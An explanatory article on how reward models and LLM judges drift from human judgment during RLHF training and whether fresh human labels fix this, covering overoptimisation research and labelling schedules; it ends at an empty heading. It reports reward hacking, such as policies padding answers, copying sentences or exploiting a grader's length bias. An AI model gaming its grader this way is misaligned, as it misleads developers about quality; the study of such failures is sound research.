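# Recalibrating reward models and LLM judges with fresh human labels during training

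## Reward models, LLM judges and the training loop that uses them

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions in ways people find useful. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, the output receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For some tasks, a short program can compute the score by checking a sum or running tests on code. The quality of a summary or a piece of advice depends on human judgment, but people cannot read everything a training run produces, so developers use an automated grader in their place.

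Two kinds of grader are common. A reward model is a neural network that developers train on human choices to give any text a single numerical score. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that scores or compares outputs by following written instructions. Researchers call the language model they are training the "policy" because it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt.

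Developers fit or check a grader on a limited set of labelled outputs, called its calibration data. Training then changes the policy's outputs, so the grader has to score text unlike anything in that set, and its judgments can stop matching people's. One response is to recalibrate the grader by collecting new human labels (a person's choice between outputs, or a person's score for one output) and adjusting it until it matches them again. Whether that is worth the money, and what else might work, depends on how the training loop is set up.

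### Why people cannot do the scoring

In an early OpenAI experiment, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. The reward model scored 2 million outputs in each main run. It was trained on about 5,000 human labels for the style tasks and up to 60,000 for summarisation, so even the run with the most labels had about one human choice for every 33 outputs.

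Price is one reason people don't score every output during training. Lambert (2025, revised September 2026) estimates in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while feedback from a strong AI model costs under a cent. At a dollar each, human judgments of 2 million outputs would cost $2 million for a single run, and teams repeat runs many times. Human scoring would also slow training. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation runs processed outputs in batches of 512, and the algorithm needs the scores for one batch before it can update the policy and generate the next. If people did the scoring, a run would have to wait for them almost 4,000 times.

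### One pass through the loop

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. The summarisation task from 2019 illustrates each step.

The team took a news article or a Reddit post and had the starting model write four summaries of it. A contractor read the original text and picked the best summary. Using four summaries instead of two gave more comparisons for each text the contractor read. The team asked for a choice instead of a score because people in early trials could not give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores, while tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful.

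The team then built the reward model by copying the language model and adding a new, randomly initialised final layer that outputs one number. They trained it in a single pass through the human choices, then rescaled its scores so that the starting model's outputs had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A score of 1 therefore meant one standard deviation above the starting model's average.

In the last step, the policy, which started as another copy of the starting model, received prompts and wrote outputs. The reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm, adjusted the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. People have no role in this step. They label again only if the team samples new outputs from the changed policy and asks for more labels, which is called iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). OpenAI applied the same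 basic loop to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and Lambert treats that version as the canonical recipe.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

A person's choice says which output is better but not by how much. To get a number out of many such choices, most reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score and that human choices reflect the scores imperfectly. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

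$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose a reward model gives summary A a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time.

Fitting the model means making the choices people really made as probable as possible. For each labelled pair the loss is

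$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

If the person chose A, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the person chose B, it is $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31, and the training step pushes B's score up and A's down. The size of the push equals the probability the model gave to the option the person rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently therefore barely change the model. With four options instead of two, as in the 2019 experiment, the denominator sums over all four scores and the rest stays the same.

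The formula depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, so a score has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, therefore recommends testing a reward model on comparisons it has not seen and on downstream results, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

The formula also discards how strongly individuals feel and how much they disagree. If 60 of 100 people prefer A, the best-fitting difference is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, whether everybody leans slightly towards A or 60 people love it and 40 cannot stand it. Economists use the same formula as the binary logit model of choice, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out in their terms that a score from pooled comparisons depends on who made the comparisons and how the method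 combines them, and that there is no neutral "human preference" behind it.

### How an LLM judge differs

A reward model's standard of quality is encoded in its weights, so a team has to gather labels and retrain the model to change it. Much of an LLM judge's standard is written in plain words in its prompt. For example, a well-known judging prompt that Lambert reproduces instructs the model to compare two answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and a few other qualities, ignore their order and length, briefly explain its judgment, and then choose one answer or declare a tie.

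For training, developers increasingly use a rubric, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines as a set of criteria for a given prompt, each covering one dimension of quality. One rubric in Lambert's book belongs to a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. It checks, among other things, that the answer has exactly five artefacts and that each comes from a different culture and period. *Grad2Reward* (2026) gives the usual conversion into a reward. The judge receives the prompt, the output and one criterion $c$ with weight $w$, and generates a verdict $z$ of true or false:

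$$r(x, o \mid c, w) = w \cdot \mathbb{I}[z = \text{True}],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $o$ the output, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the verdict is true and 0 otherwise. With three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, an output that meets the first and the last earns 7 points out of 10. Because the judge samples its verdict, the same output can earn different rewards on different tries. Developers often set the sampling temperature to zero to reduce this.

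Rewriting a judge's criteria can change its accuracy substantially. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), a team at Meta broke broad criteria into narrower ones and filtered out those that overlapped or favoured worse responses. These changes to the rubric alone raised the judges' accuracy on JudgeBench, a test set for LLM judges, by as much as 17.7 percentage points. But a careless edit can also shift thousands of verdicts at once. The rubric is also only part of the standard, because how the judge interprets a term like "well organised" depends on the underlying model's weights, and editing the rubric doesn't reveal what those weights contain.

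LLM judging can cost very little. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run in which a Gemini model judged responses on an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria per prompt, and judging for 50 training steps cost about $12. The average rubric score on the validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. That gain is hard to interpret because the same judge supplied both the training reward and the final score, and the team had also used those prompts to choose which version of the policy to keep. A check with a second judge also found a gain but was inconclusive. The run therefore shows that the policy learned to satisfy this judge, but not how much improvement people would have noticed.

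In practice the two kinds of grader overlap. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the labels in the standard reward-model recipe as coming from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of labels, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, remains in the grader, and the policy can learn it.

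### The KL penalty

If the policy could chase the grader's score without limit, it might end up writing text that scores well and reads badly. Most implementations therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, of which they keep a frozen copy. Ziegler and colleagues used the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the grader's score for output $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Take an output that has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.3, and a score of 1.5 becomes a reward of 1.2. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy has moved. In the style tasks the team adjusted $\beta$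 during training to hold this distance at 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing.

The penalty there kept the policy's outputs varied and stopped the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model's scores were valid. It also kept the text coherent and on topic, which was needed because the labellers had judged only style.

How much restraint does a given $\beta$ provide? For a fixed grader, the policy that earns the highest penalised reward has a known form:

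$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the value the team used for news articles, a one-point advantage in score multiplies an output's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Real runs move towards this optimum but stop well short of it. If the grader wrongly awards an extra point for a stock phrase, training favours that phrase as strongly as it would a real one-point improvement. The penalty limits how far the model moves from where it started, but it does not depend on whether the grader is right. This allows overoptimisation, in which the grader's score keeps rising while quality by the intended standard falls.

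### Agreement, calibration and distribution shift

Agreement is how often, or how closely, a grader's judgments match human labels on the same outputs. If a reward model and a person pick the same summary in 70 of 100 pairs, agreement is 70%. This figure needs to be compared with chance and with how often people agree with one another. Guessing gives 50% on pairs and 25% on choices of four. In the 2019 experiment, the researchers agreed among themselves about 60% of the time on choices of four, but with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on the cheerful-writing task and 46% on Reddit summaries. Even high agreement does not guarantee a useful training signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that letting LLM judges give finer-grained ratings often improved the policies trained on them without consistently making the judgments more accurate.

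"Calibrated" has a separate meaning in statistics, where it describes probabilities that match observed frequencies. Among all pairs for which a reward model gives the favoured output a 73% chance of being chosen, people should choose that output about 73% of the time. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss encourages this. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on image generators that covers the same loss, shows that minimising it moves the predicted win rates towards the human win rates in the dataset.

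A grader can have either property without the other. Doubling every score a reward model gives moves the summaries at 1.5 and 0.5 to 3 and 1. The model still ranks every pair as before, so its agreement with people is unchanged, but its prediction for that pair rises from 73% to 88%. If the order within each pair is random, a grader that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless. The literature does not always distinguish these senses of calibration. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), for example, describes reward models as "miscalibrated with human preferences" at high rewards, meaning that their scores match people's judgments less well there, which is the problem recalibration is supposed to repair.

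Both properties hold only for the outputs used to measure them. Outputs are on-policy if the current policy produced them, which excludes summaries that the starting model wrote before training. Distribution shift is the difference between the outputs a grader was fitted on and those it now scores. With the 2019 summariser, for example, the starting model opened its summaries of news articles with the article's first three words about 10% of the time, and the trained policy did so about 78% of the time. A reward model fitted only to the starting model's summaries would have had few of these copied openings to learn from.

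### Four views on what to do

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would sample from the current policy throughout training, ask people to label the new outputs, and refit the grader. Ziegler and colleagues did this for summarisation, retraining the reward model 19 times during a run, and Anthropic later updated its reward models and policies weekly in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Others would correct the grader without new human labels, using existing or machine-generated information to adjust its scores or instructions. A third group accepts that the grader is reliable only near its calibration data, and would leave it fixed and limit how hard the policy can optimise against it. The KL penalty is the most familiar way to do this.

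The remaining view is that the labels themselves may be unreliable. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers preferred the trained policy's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, although the policy mostly copied whole sentences from the post. The team suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, more labels from the same people would have taught the reward model the same shortcut.

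## How a grader's agreement with humans falls as the policy changes

A grader's agreement with people falls during training for two reasons. The policy starts producing outputs unlike any that people labelled, and the grader may score them wrongly. Training also makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those scored too highly, so the grader's errors turn up far more often than in a random sample. Both usually happen together, but either alone can lower agreement.

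### Outputs the labels never covered

An invented example shows the effect of missing labels. Suppose people care about an answer's quality $q$, on some numerical scale, and its length $\ell$, in hundreds of words. They welcome extra detail up to 300 words and find anything beyond that tiresome, so an answer's value to them is

$$v(q,\ell)=\begin{cases} q+\ell & \text{if } \ell\le 3,\\ q+6-\ell & \text{if } \ell>3.\end{cases}$$

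The starting policy writes answers of 100 to 300 words, and people label pairs of them. A grader fitted to those labels learns the formula $q+\ell$, which is exactly right in that range. On further answers from the same policy it would rank every pair correctly. Now let the policy write something longer:

| Answer | Quality | Length | Grader's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
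| Long | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The grader scores the long answer 2 points higher, while people score the short one 4 points higher. If two answers are equally good and both run past 300 words, the grader picks the wrong one every time. Another 10,000 labels on answers of 100 to 300 words would not help, because $q+\ell$ fits all of them perfectly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses nearly the same example to explain how a reward model fails outside its training data. The paper reports that this also happened in other experiments, where the optimised policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

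A reward model can favour length even on ordinary text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked whether their larger reward model preferred the edited versions. It did 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. But when the edits made the summary shorter, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

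### Errors that training selects

In the invented example, the policy moves to 600 words because the grader rewards length. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the long answer over the short one by $e^2$, or about 7. If the grader had scored the two answers as people do, the optimal policy would have divided those odds by $e^4$, or about 55. When the grader instead scores a good output too low, training makes that output rarer, so it drops out of the samples and overestimates make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

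Selection lowers agreement even if the policy never writes anything new. Gao and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which a grader's score is the true value $X$ plus an independent random error $Z$. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, an output with score $s$ has an expected true value of

$$E[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If true quality and the grader's errors have equal variances, an output that scores 4 has a true quality of 2 on average, and the grader ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If we keep only the 1% of outputs with the highest scores, it ranks about 59% of pairs correctly, because the remaining scores lie close together and the errors still vary widely. All of these outputs came from the starting policy, so the labels cover them as well as before.

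In this model, true value still rises with the score, but half as fast. Random errors of this kind can therefore explain why a policy's true value rises less than its score, but not why it falls. A decline requires errors with a different distribution, or a pattern that holds among the labelled outputs but fails beyond them, as in the length example. Gao and colleagues think the failure of such patterns caused most of the decline in their experiments.

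Selection can also favor features that merely correlate with quality. If informative answers tend to be longer, a grader may learn to reward length. The policy can then raise its score by padding its answers.

### Why unlimited labels from the first policy may not be enough

The length example is artificial in that the starting policy never writes more than 300 words. A real language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough samples it would produce a few 600-word answers for people to label. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why even unlimited labels on the starting policy's samples can leave the grader wrong.

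Let $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta)$ be the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with weights $\theta$ on pairs of outputs from policy $\pi$. Developers collect labels on the first policy, $\pi_1$. As the number of labels grows, the loss of the fitted model approaches that of the best available weights for that policy,

$$\theta^{\circ} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\pi_1}(\theta).$$

Training later needs scores for the outputs of a changed policy, $\pi_i$, for which the best weights are

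$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta).$$

By the definition of a minimum,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^{\circ}) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^{*}).$$

The two sides are equal if some setting of the weights reproduces human preferences exactly. That setting would fit every policy's outputs best, and with enough labels it would make no difference which policy produced the labeled outputs. Ackermann and colleagues assume that no such setting exists, a condition called misspecification. The fitted model is then a compromise, most accurate on the outputs the first policy produces often. When the policy changes, a different compromise would be better, a problem known as covariate shift under misspecification.

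In the length example, the best compromise changes with the policy. Suppose the grader can represent the effect of length only as a straight line. If lengths are spread evenly from 100 to 300 words, the best line has a slope of +1 per 100 words. From 100 to 500 words, the rise and fall in value cancel out and the best slope is 0. From 300 to 600 words, the best slope is −1. More labels would make each slope estimate more precise, but no single line fits all three policies. A grader that could represent the bend at 300 words could fit all three once it had enough labels on both sides of the bend.

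The mistake carries over into the policy because the scores from $\theta^{\circ}$ determine the direction of each update. Training may therefore never reach the best policy.

Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the argument with a small simulation. The policy is a normal distribution over points on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. At the start, the reward model ranked pairs of the policy's points accurately. As the policy moved, that accuracy dropped quickly, and the true reward rose for a while and then fell. Refitting the reward model with the old labels reweighted towards the current policy restored much of the accuracy and let the policy keep improving. The simulation involved no people, and the researchers chose a reward model too simple for its task.

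It is harder to say how much this matters for a large reward model, because the inequality gives no size for the gap and a network with billions of weights can represent very complicated preferences. For such a network, a shortage of labels on rare outputs may do more damage than misspecification. The inequality also compares two graders on the same outputs, so we need measurements to show whether agreement falls from one policy to the next.

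### What human labellers found

In the most direct experiment with people, from 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies against one reward model and varied the strength of the KL penalty, so that some policies stayed close to the starting model and others moved far away. One ended up 250 nats from the start, at least 25 times as far as Ziegler and colleagues had let their style policies move. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts.

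Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the labellers' preference for them fell further below the reward model's prediction. At the extreme, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. The team tested an early version of its reward model, so the results do not show where the turning point would lie for the final version.

In the same paper, ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models. On pairs from the policy trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level. The team had not trained that policy on ROUGE, so training would not have favoured ROUGE's mistakes, and the drop probably came from the change in the outputs themselves. The reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of the later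 pairs, but the team had been retraining them on its accumulated labels, including labels for samples from trained policies.

Part of any such drop may occur because the answers being compared are closer in quality. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from Anthropic, reports that its final preference model (the paper's name for a reward model) agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test pairs from the initial models. Agreement was 70% on pairs from models that chose the highest-scoring of several drafts, and 67% on pairs from policies trained by reinforcement learning. The preference model had been trained on labels from all three groups, so unfamiliar answers cannot account for the whole decline. The paper concludes that good answers are harder to tell apart. The smaller number of labels from the reinforcement-learning policies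 may also have contributed, with about 22,000 helpfulness comparisons against 44,000 from the initial models.

Crowdworkers also tested snapshots of the policy from different points in training. They chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn, and the researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings. The preference model had predicted much larger gains than the ratings showed, partly because it had scored a different kind of conversation. During training, it scored single replies to dialogues that other models had written, but in the tests the snapshots had written the earlier replies too. When the researchers used it to score the test conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. A grader's inputs can thus differ from its calibration data because the prompts have changed, as well as because the policy has.

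### What simulations with a gold grader found

Tracing a full curve of quality against optimisation takes a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a gold grader, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier work. The gold grader labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as the better one. The team kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to fit smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against these smaller models and measured the results with the gold grader.

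The researchers compared two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning, mostly with no KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed

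$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain over the starting policy, and each $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is a fitted constant. These $\beta$s are unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the loss that eventually overtakes it. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha_{\text{bon}}/2\beta_{\text{bon}}$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$, and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the formulas because they fitted the data well, rather than deriving them from theory. But they settled on the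 best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so the decline was gentler. More labels also helped, although reward models of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar improvement, so a safe KL divergence for one method is a poor guide to a safe one for the other.

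These curves measure agreement with a model, and Gao and colleagues point out that the results might not carry over to people because reward models resemble one another. If the small and large models share a weakness, answers that exploit it score well in the simulation. The simulation also leaves out cases where labellers choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also used a model as the standard, but in a different way. It split its human comparisons in half and fitted a separate preference model to each half, then trained policies on one model's scores and used the other to check the results. The two models gave similar average scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores. Larger preference models were more robust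 than small ones.

This experiment works well for exposing errors that training has selected, because the second model had no influence on the policy and its accidental errors should not raise the scores. But both halves came from the same pool of conversations, so any gap in that pool could affect both models. In the length example, both models would learn the formula $q+\ell$ and agree perfectly on a 600-word answer that people disliked. The researchers also note this limitation, so 150,000 samples is better read as the point where this test first detected a problem than as a safe limit.

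The formula for reinforcement learning also describes *direct alignment* methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to win rates judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in the square root of KL fit about as well as the formula, so the rise and fall in win rate is better established than its exact shape. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length when they moved beyond their training data.

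### What 2025 and 2026 work adds

Recent experiments examine how a wrong score changes the policy. Many current algorithms sample several answers to a prompt and subtract the group's average score from each answer's score to get its advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue that the damage from wrong scores comes largely from advantages with the wrong sign.

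In the table above, the grader scores the long answer 8 and the short one 6. The average is 7, so their advantages are +1 and −1. People's values of 2 and 6 would give advantages of −2 and +2. Both signs are wrong, so training promotes the worse answer over the better one. If the grader had instead overrated both answers by 10 points, the advantages would have been correct and the error harmless. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the effect on training, which depends on how the errors differ between answers in the same group.

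Ono and colleagues assume that overoptimisation often happens because an answer's advantage has the wrong sign. Their remedy gives less weight to answers whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model. They tested it on summarisation and chatbot tasks, with a gold grader in place of people. The reward model stayed fixed, but it ranked the policy's outputs more accurately during training than it did under the standard method. This supports the idea that selection causes part of the fall in agreement. It is not conclusive, because weaker updates might also keep the policy closer to the labelled outputs.

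Gao and colleagues had found no tidy formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the outputs' true values as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ such draws exceeds the average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. A policy that may move $K$ nats can, roughly speaking, pick the best of $e^K$ outputs. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs, so they cannot identify a winner from a larger field. The possible gain $\Delta$ in true value is therefore limited by whichever is smaller:

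$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the limit set by the labels, the grader's score can go on rising but the guaranteed ceiling on true value does not.

The theory assumes that a label on one output gives no information about any other, but real reward models generalise. The researchers therefore tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold grader and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ could reach. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which fits better. $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ explained much less, at 80.3% and 57.1%. The pattern held when the researchers added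 enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

Either of the better formulas implies steeply diminishing returns. Raising the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. Every comparison in these experiments used outputs from one fixed starting policy, so the slow growth applies to labelling more outputs from that policy. Labels on a later policy's outputs could be worth considerably more. Aouad and colleagues leave to future work tests with human preferences, policy training and labels chosen along the way.

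## The case for fresh human labels throughout training

The most direct way to find out what people think of a new kind of output is to ask them. In the length example, a few dozen human choices between 300-word and 600-word answers would have revealed that people dislike the longer ones, which more labels on answers of up to 300 words could not have done.

Sampling from the current policy also helps a team choose which outputs to have people label. A language model can produce far more kinds of text than anyone could label, and most of a grader's mistakes do no harm because the policy never writes the affected text. Training favors outputs that the grader overrates, so the policy's latest samples are a good place to look for harmful mistakes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly suggests that Anthropic's preference model was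 unreliable at high scores because it had learned from few high-quality outputs, and that a policy trained to score highly would supply more of them.

An LLM judge can also label new outputs, and far more cheaply than people can, but someone has to check whether its verdicts on those outputs match people's. Supporters of continued labelling argue that this check itself requires fresh human labels.

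### Training on early labels only

The classic evidence comes from games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents that could not see the score. People picked the better of two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A reward model learned from these choices to assign a reward to each moment, so that the preferred clip would have the higher total. The agent trained on the predicted rewards while people continued to compare clips of its latest behaviour.

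To test whether the later labels mattered, the researchers repeated the training with labels gathered only at the beginning. In these tests, a program replaced the human labelers and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. It supplied 700 labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The reward models trained on early clips did poorly, and the agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

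The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player constantly misses the ball and rarely beats its opponent, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won points. The simulated labeller made no mistakes, so the problem came from the clips it labelled.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally needs to continue alongside reinforcement learning. Their experiment is weaker evidence that this holds for language models, because their agents began with random behaviour and their skilled play looked nothing like the clips people labelled early on. A language model can already write coherent text before reinforcement learning begins, so its outputs may change less, which may make later labels less useful.

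The researchers kept collecting labels during training but asked for most of them early. They made the labelling rate inversely proportional to the number of training steps completed, so it halved each time that number doubled. People would therefore supply as many labels between steps 1 million and 2 million as between steps 2 million and 4 million. The researchers wanted a reward model that was good from the start and could still adapt as the agent reached new situations.

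### Labelling while a language model trains

Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues tried continuous labelling on text. They set a target for the number of labels the team should have before the policy produced its $n$th output:

$$l(n) = N_r^0 + (N_r - N_r^0)\left(1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right).$$

Here $N_r^0$ is the number of labels collected before policy training, $N_r$ is the total for the whole run, and $N_\pi$ is the number of outputs (2 million). Halfway through the run, $n/N_\pi$ is 1/2 and the large bracket equals $1 - 1/4$, so three-quarters of the additional labels should have arrived.

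Suppose a team has a budget of 60,000 labels and collects 10,000 before training. The target for the halfway point is $10{,}000 + 0.75 \times 50{,}000 = 47{,}500$ labels, which leaves 12,500 for the second half. The planned labeling rate starts at one new label per 20 outputs, drops to one per 40 by the halfway point, and reaches zero by the end.

If the labels fell behind the target, training paused until they caught up. The system kept at least 1,000 requests outstanding so that labellers always had work, which meant the labels were always slightly out of date. At the opening rate in the example, the policy produces 20,000 outputs, or about 39 batches of 512, in the time it takes to receive 1,000 labels.

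The team fitted the reward model before the run and refitted it 19 times, at evenly spaced values of the label target. The refits were most frequent early on because labels arrived fastest then. If the 19 refits divided the additional labels into 20 equal portions, the tenth refit came 29% of the way through the run and the last came at 78%, so the policy trained against a fixed reward model for the remaining 22%.

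Each refit of the reward model started from the original language model, with a new final layer, and used all the labels collected so far.

The system also measured progress during the run. It collected comparisons at a constant rate, showing labellers two outputs from the starting model and two from the current policy, and recorded how often they chose one of the policy's. It then added these labels to the reward model's training data. This reuse did not bias the measurement, because labellers judged the policy before any reward model was trained on their labels. But a team that wants to check how well the reward model agrees with people still needs a separate audit set.

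### Why summaries benefited and style did not

Ziegler and colleagues compared a summarisation policy trained with continued labelling to one trained only with labels on the starting model's outputs. Both used 60,000 labels. In their introduction, they say that labellers preferred the policy with continued labelling 71% of the time on Reddit posts, but their results table gives 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. Each figure in the table comes from 1,024 texts, with three labellers voting on each.

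Differences between training runs make the size of the advantage uncertain. On Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which the team attributed to noise. The policy with more labels should have won, so this result suggests that chance can shift a comparison by at least 10 points. The advantage of continued labelling was 14 or 15 points above an even split and appeared on both datasets, so it is probably real.

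Continued labelling made no clear difference on the style tasks. With 5,000 labels each, the two methods tied on cheerful writing, and continued labelling won 52% of comparisons on descriptive writing. The researchers suggest that these tasks may need very little data. Policies trained with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels on the starting model's outputs performed about equally well, so further labels had little left to improve.

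Another likely reason is that different judgments became important as the summaries changed. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found only 6 accurate ones from the starting model. If each summary's accuracy was independent of the others', only about 18% of the early comparisons would have included two or more accurate summaries. Those labels would have taught the reward model much more about avoiding false statements than about choosing between accurate summaries. After training with continued labels, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, mostly because the policy copied whole sentences. Cheerfulness, by contrast, probably looks much the same in a trained policy's writing as in the starting model's.

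The style policies may also have changed less, because the team held them to 6 or 10 nats from the starting model but set no target for summarisation. The tasks therefore differed in difficulty, number of labels and how far the policy could move from the starting model, and the results do not show which difference mattered most.

Ziegler and colleagues also found continuous labelling difficult to run. Labelling, reward-model training and policy training all depended on one another, so a bug in any of them could break the whole process. Quality control also suffered. Scale AI, which provided the labellers, mixed in test questions that had known answers and were drawn from the starting model's outputs. As the policy changed, labellers could tell the test questions from the real ones. By the time Scale identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have learned from their choices.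 The researchers planned to switch to batches, in which a team trains a policy against a fixed reward model, labels the new policy's outputs, refits the reward model and repeats.

### Weekly cycles at Anthropic and Meta

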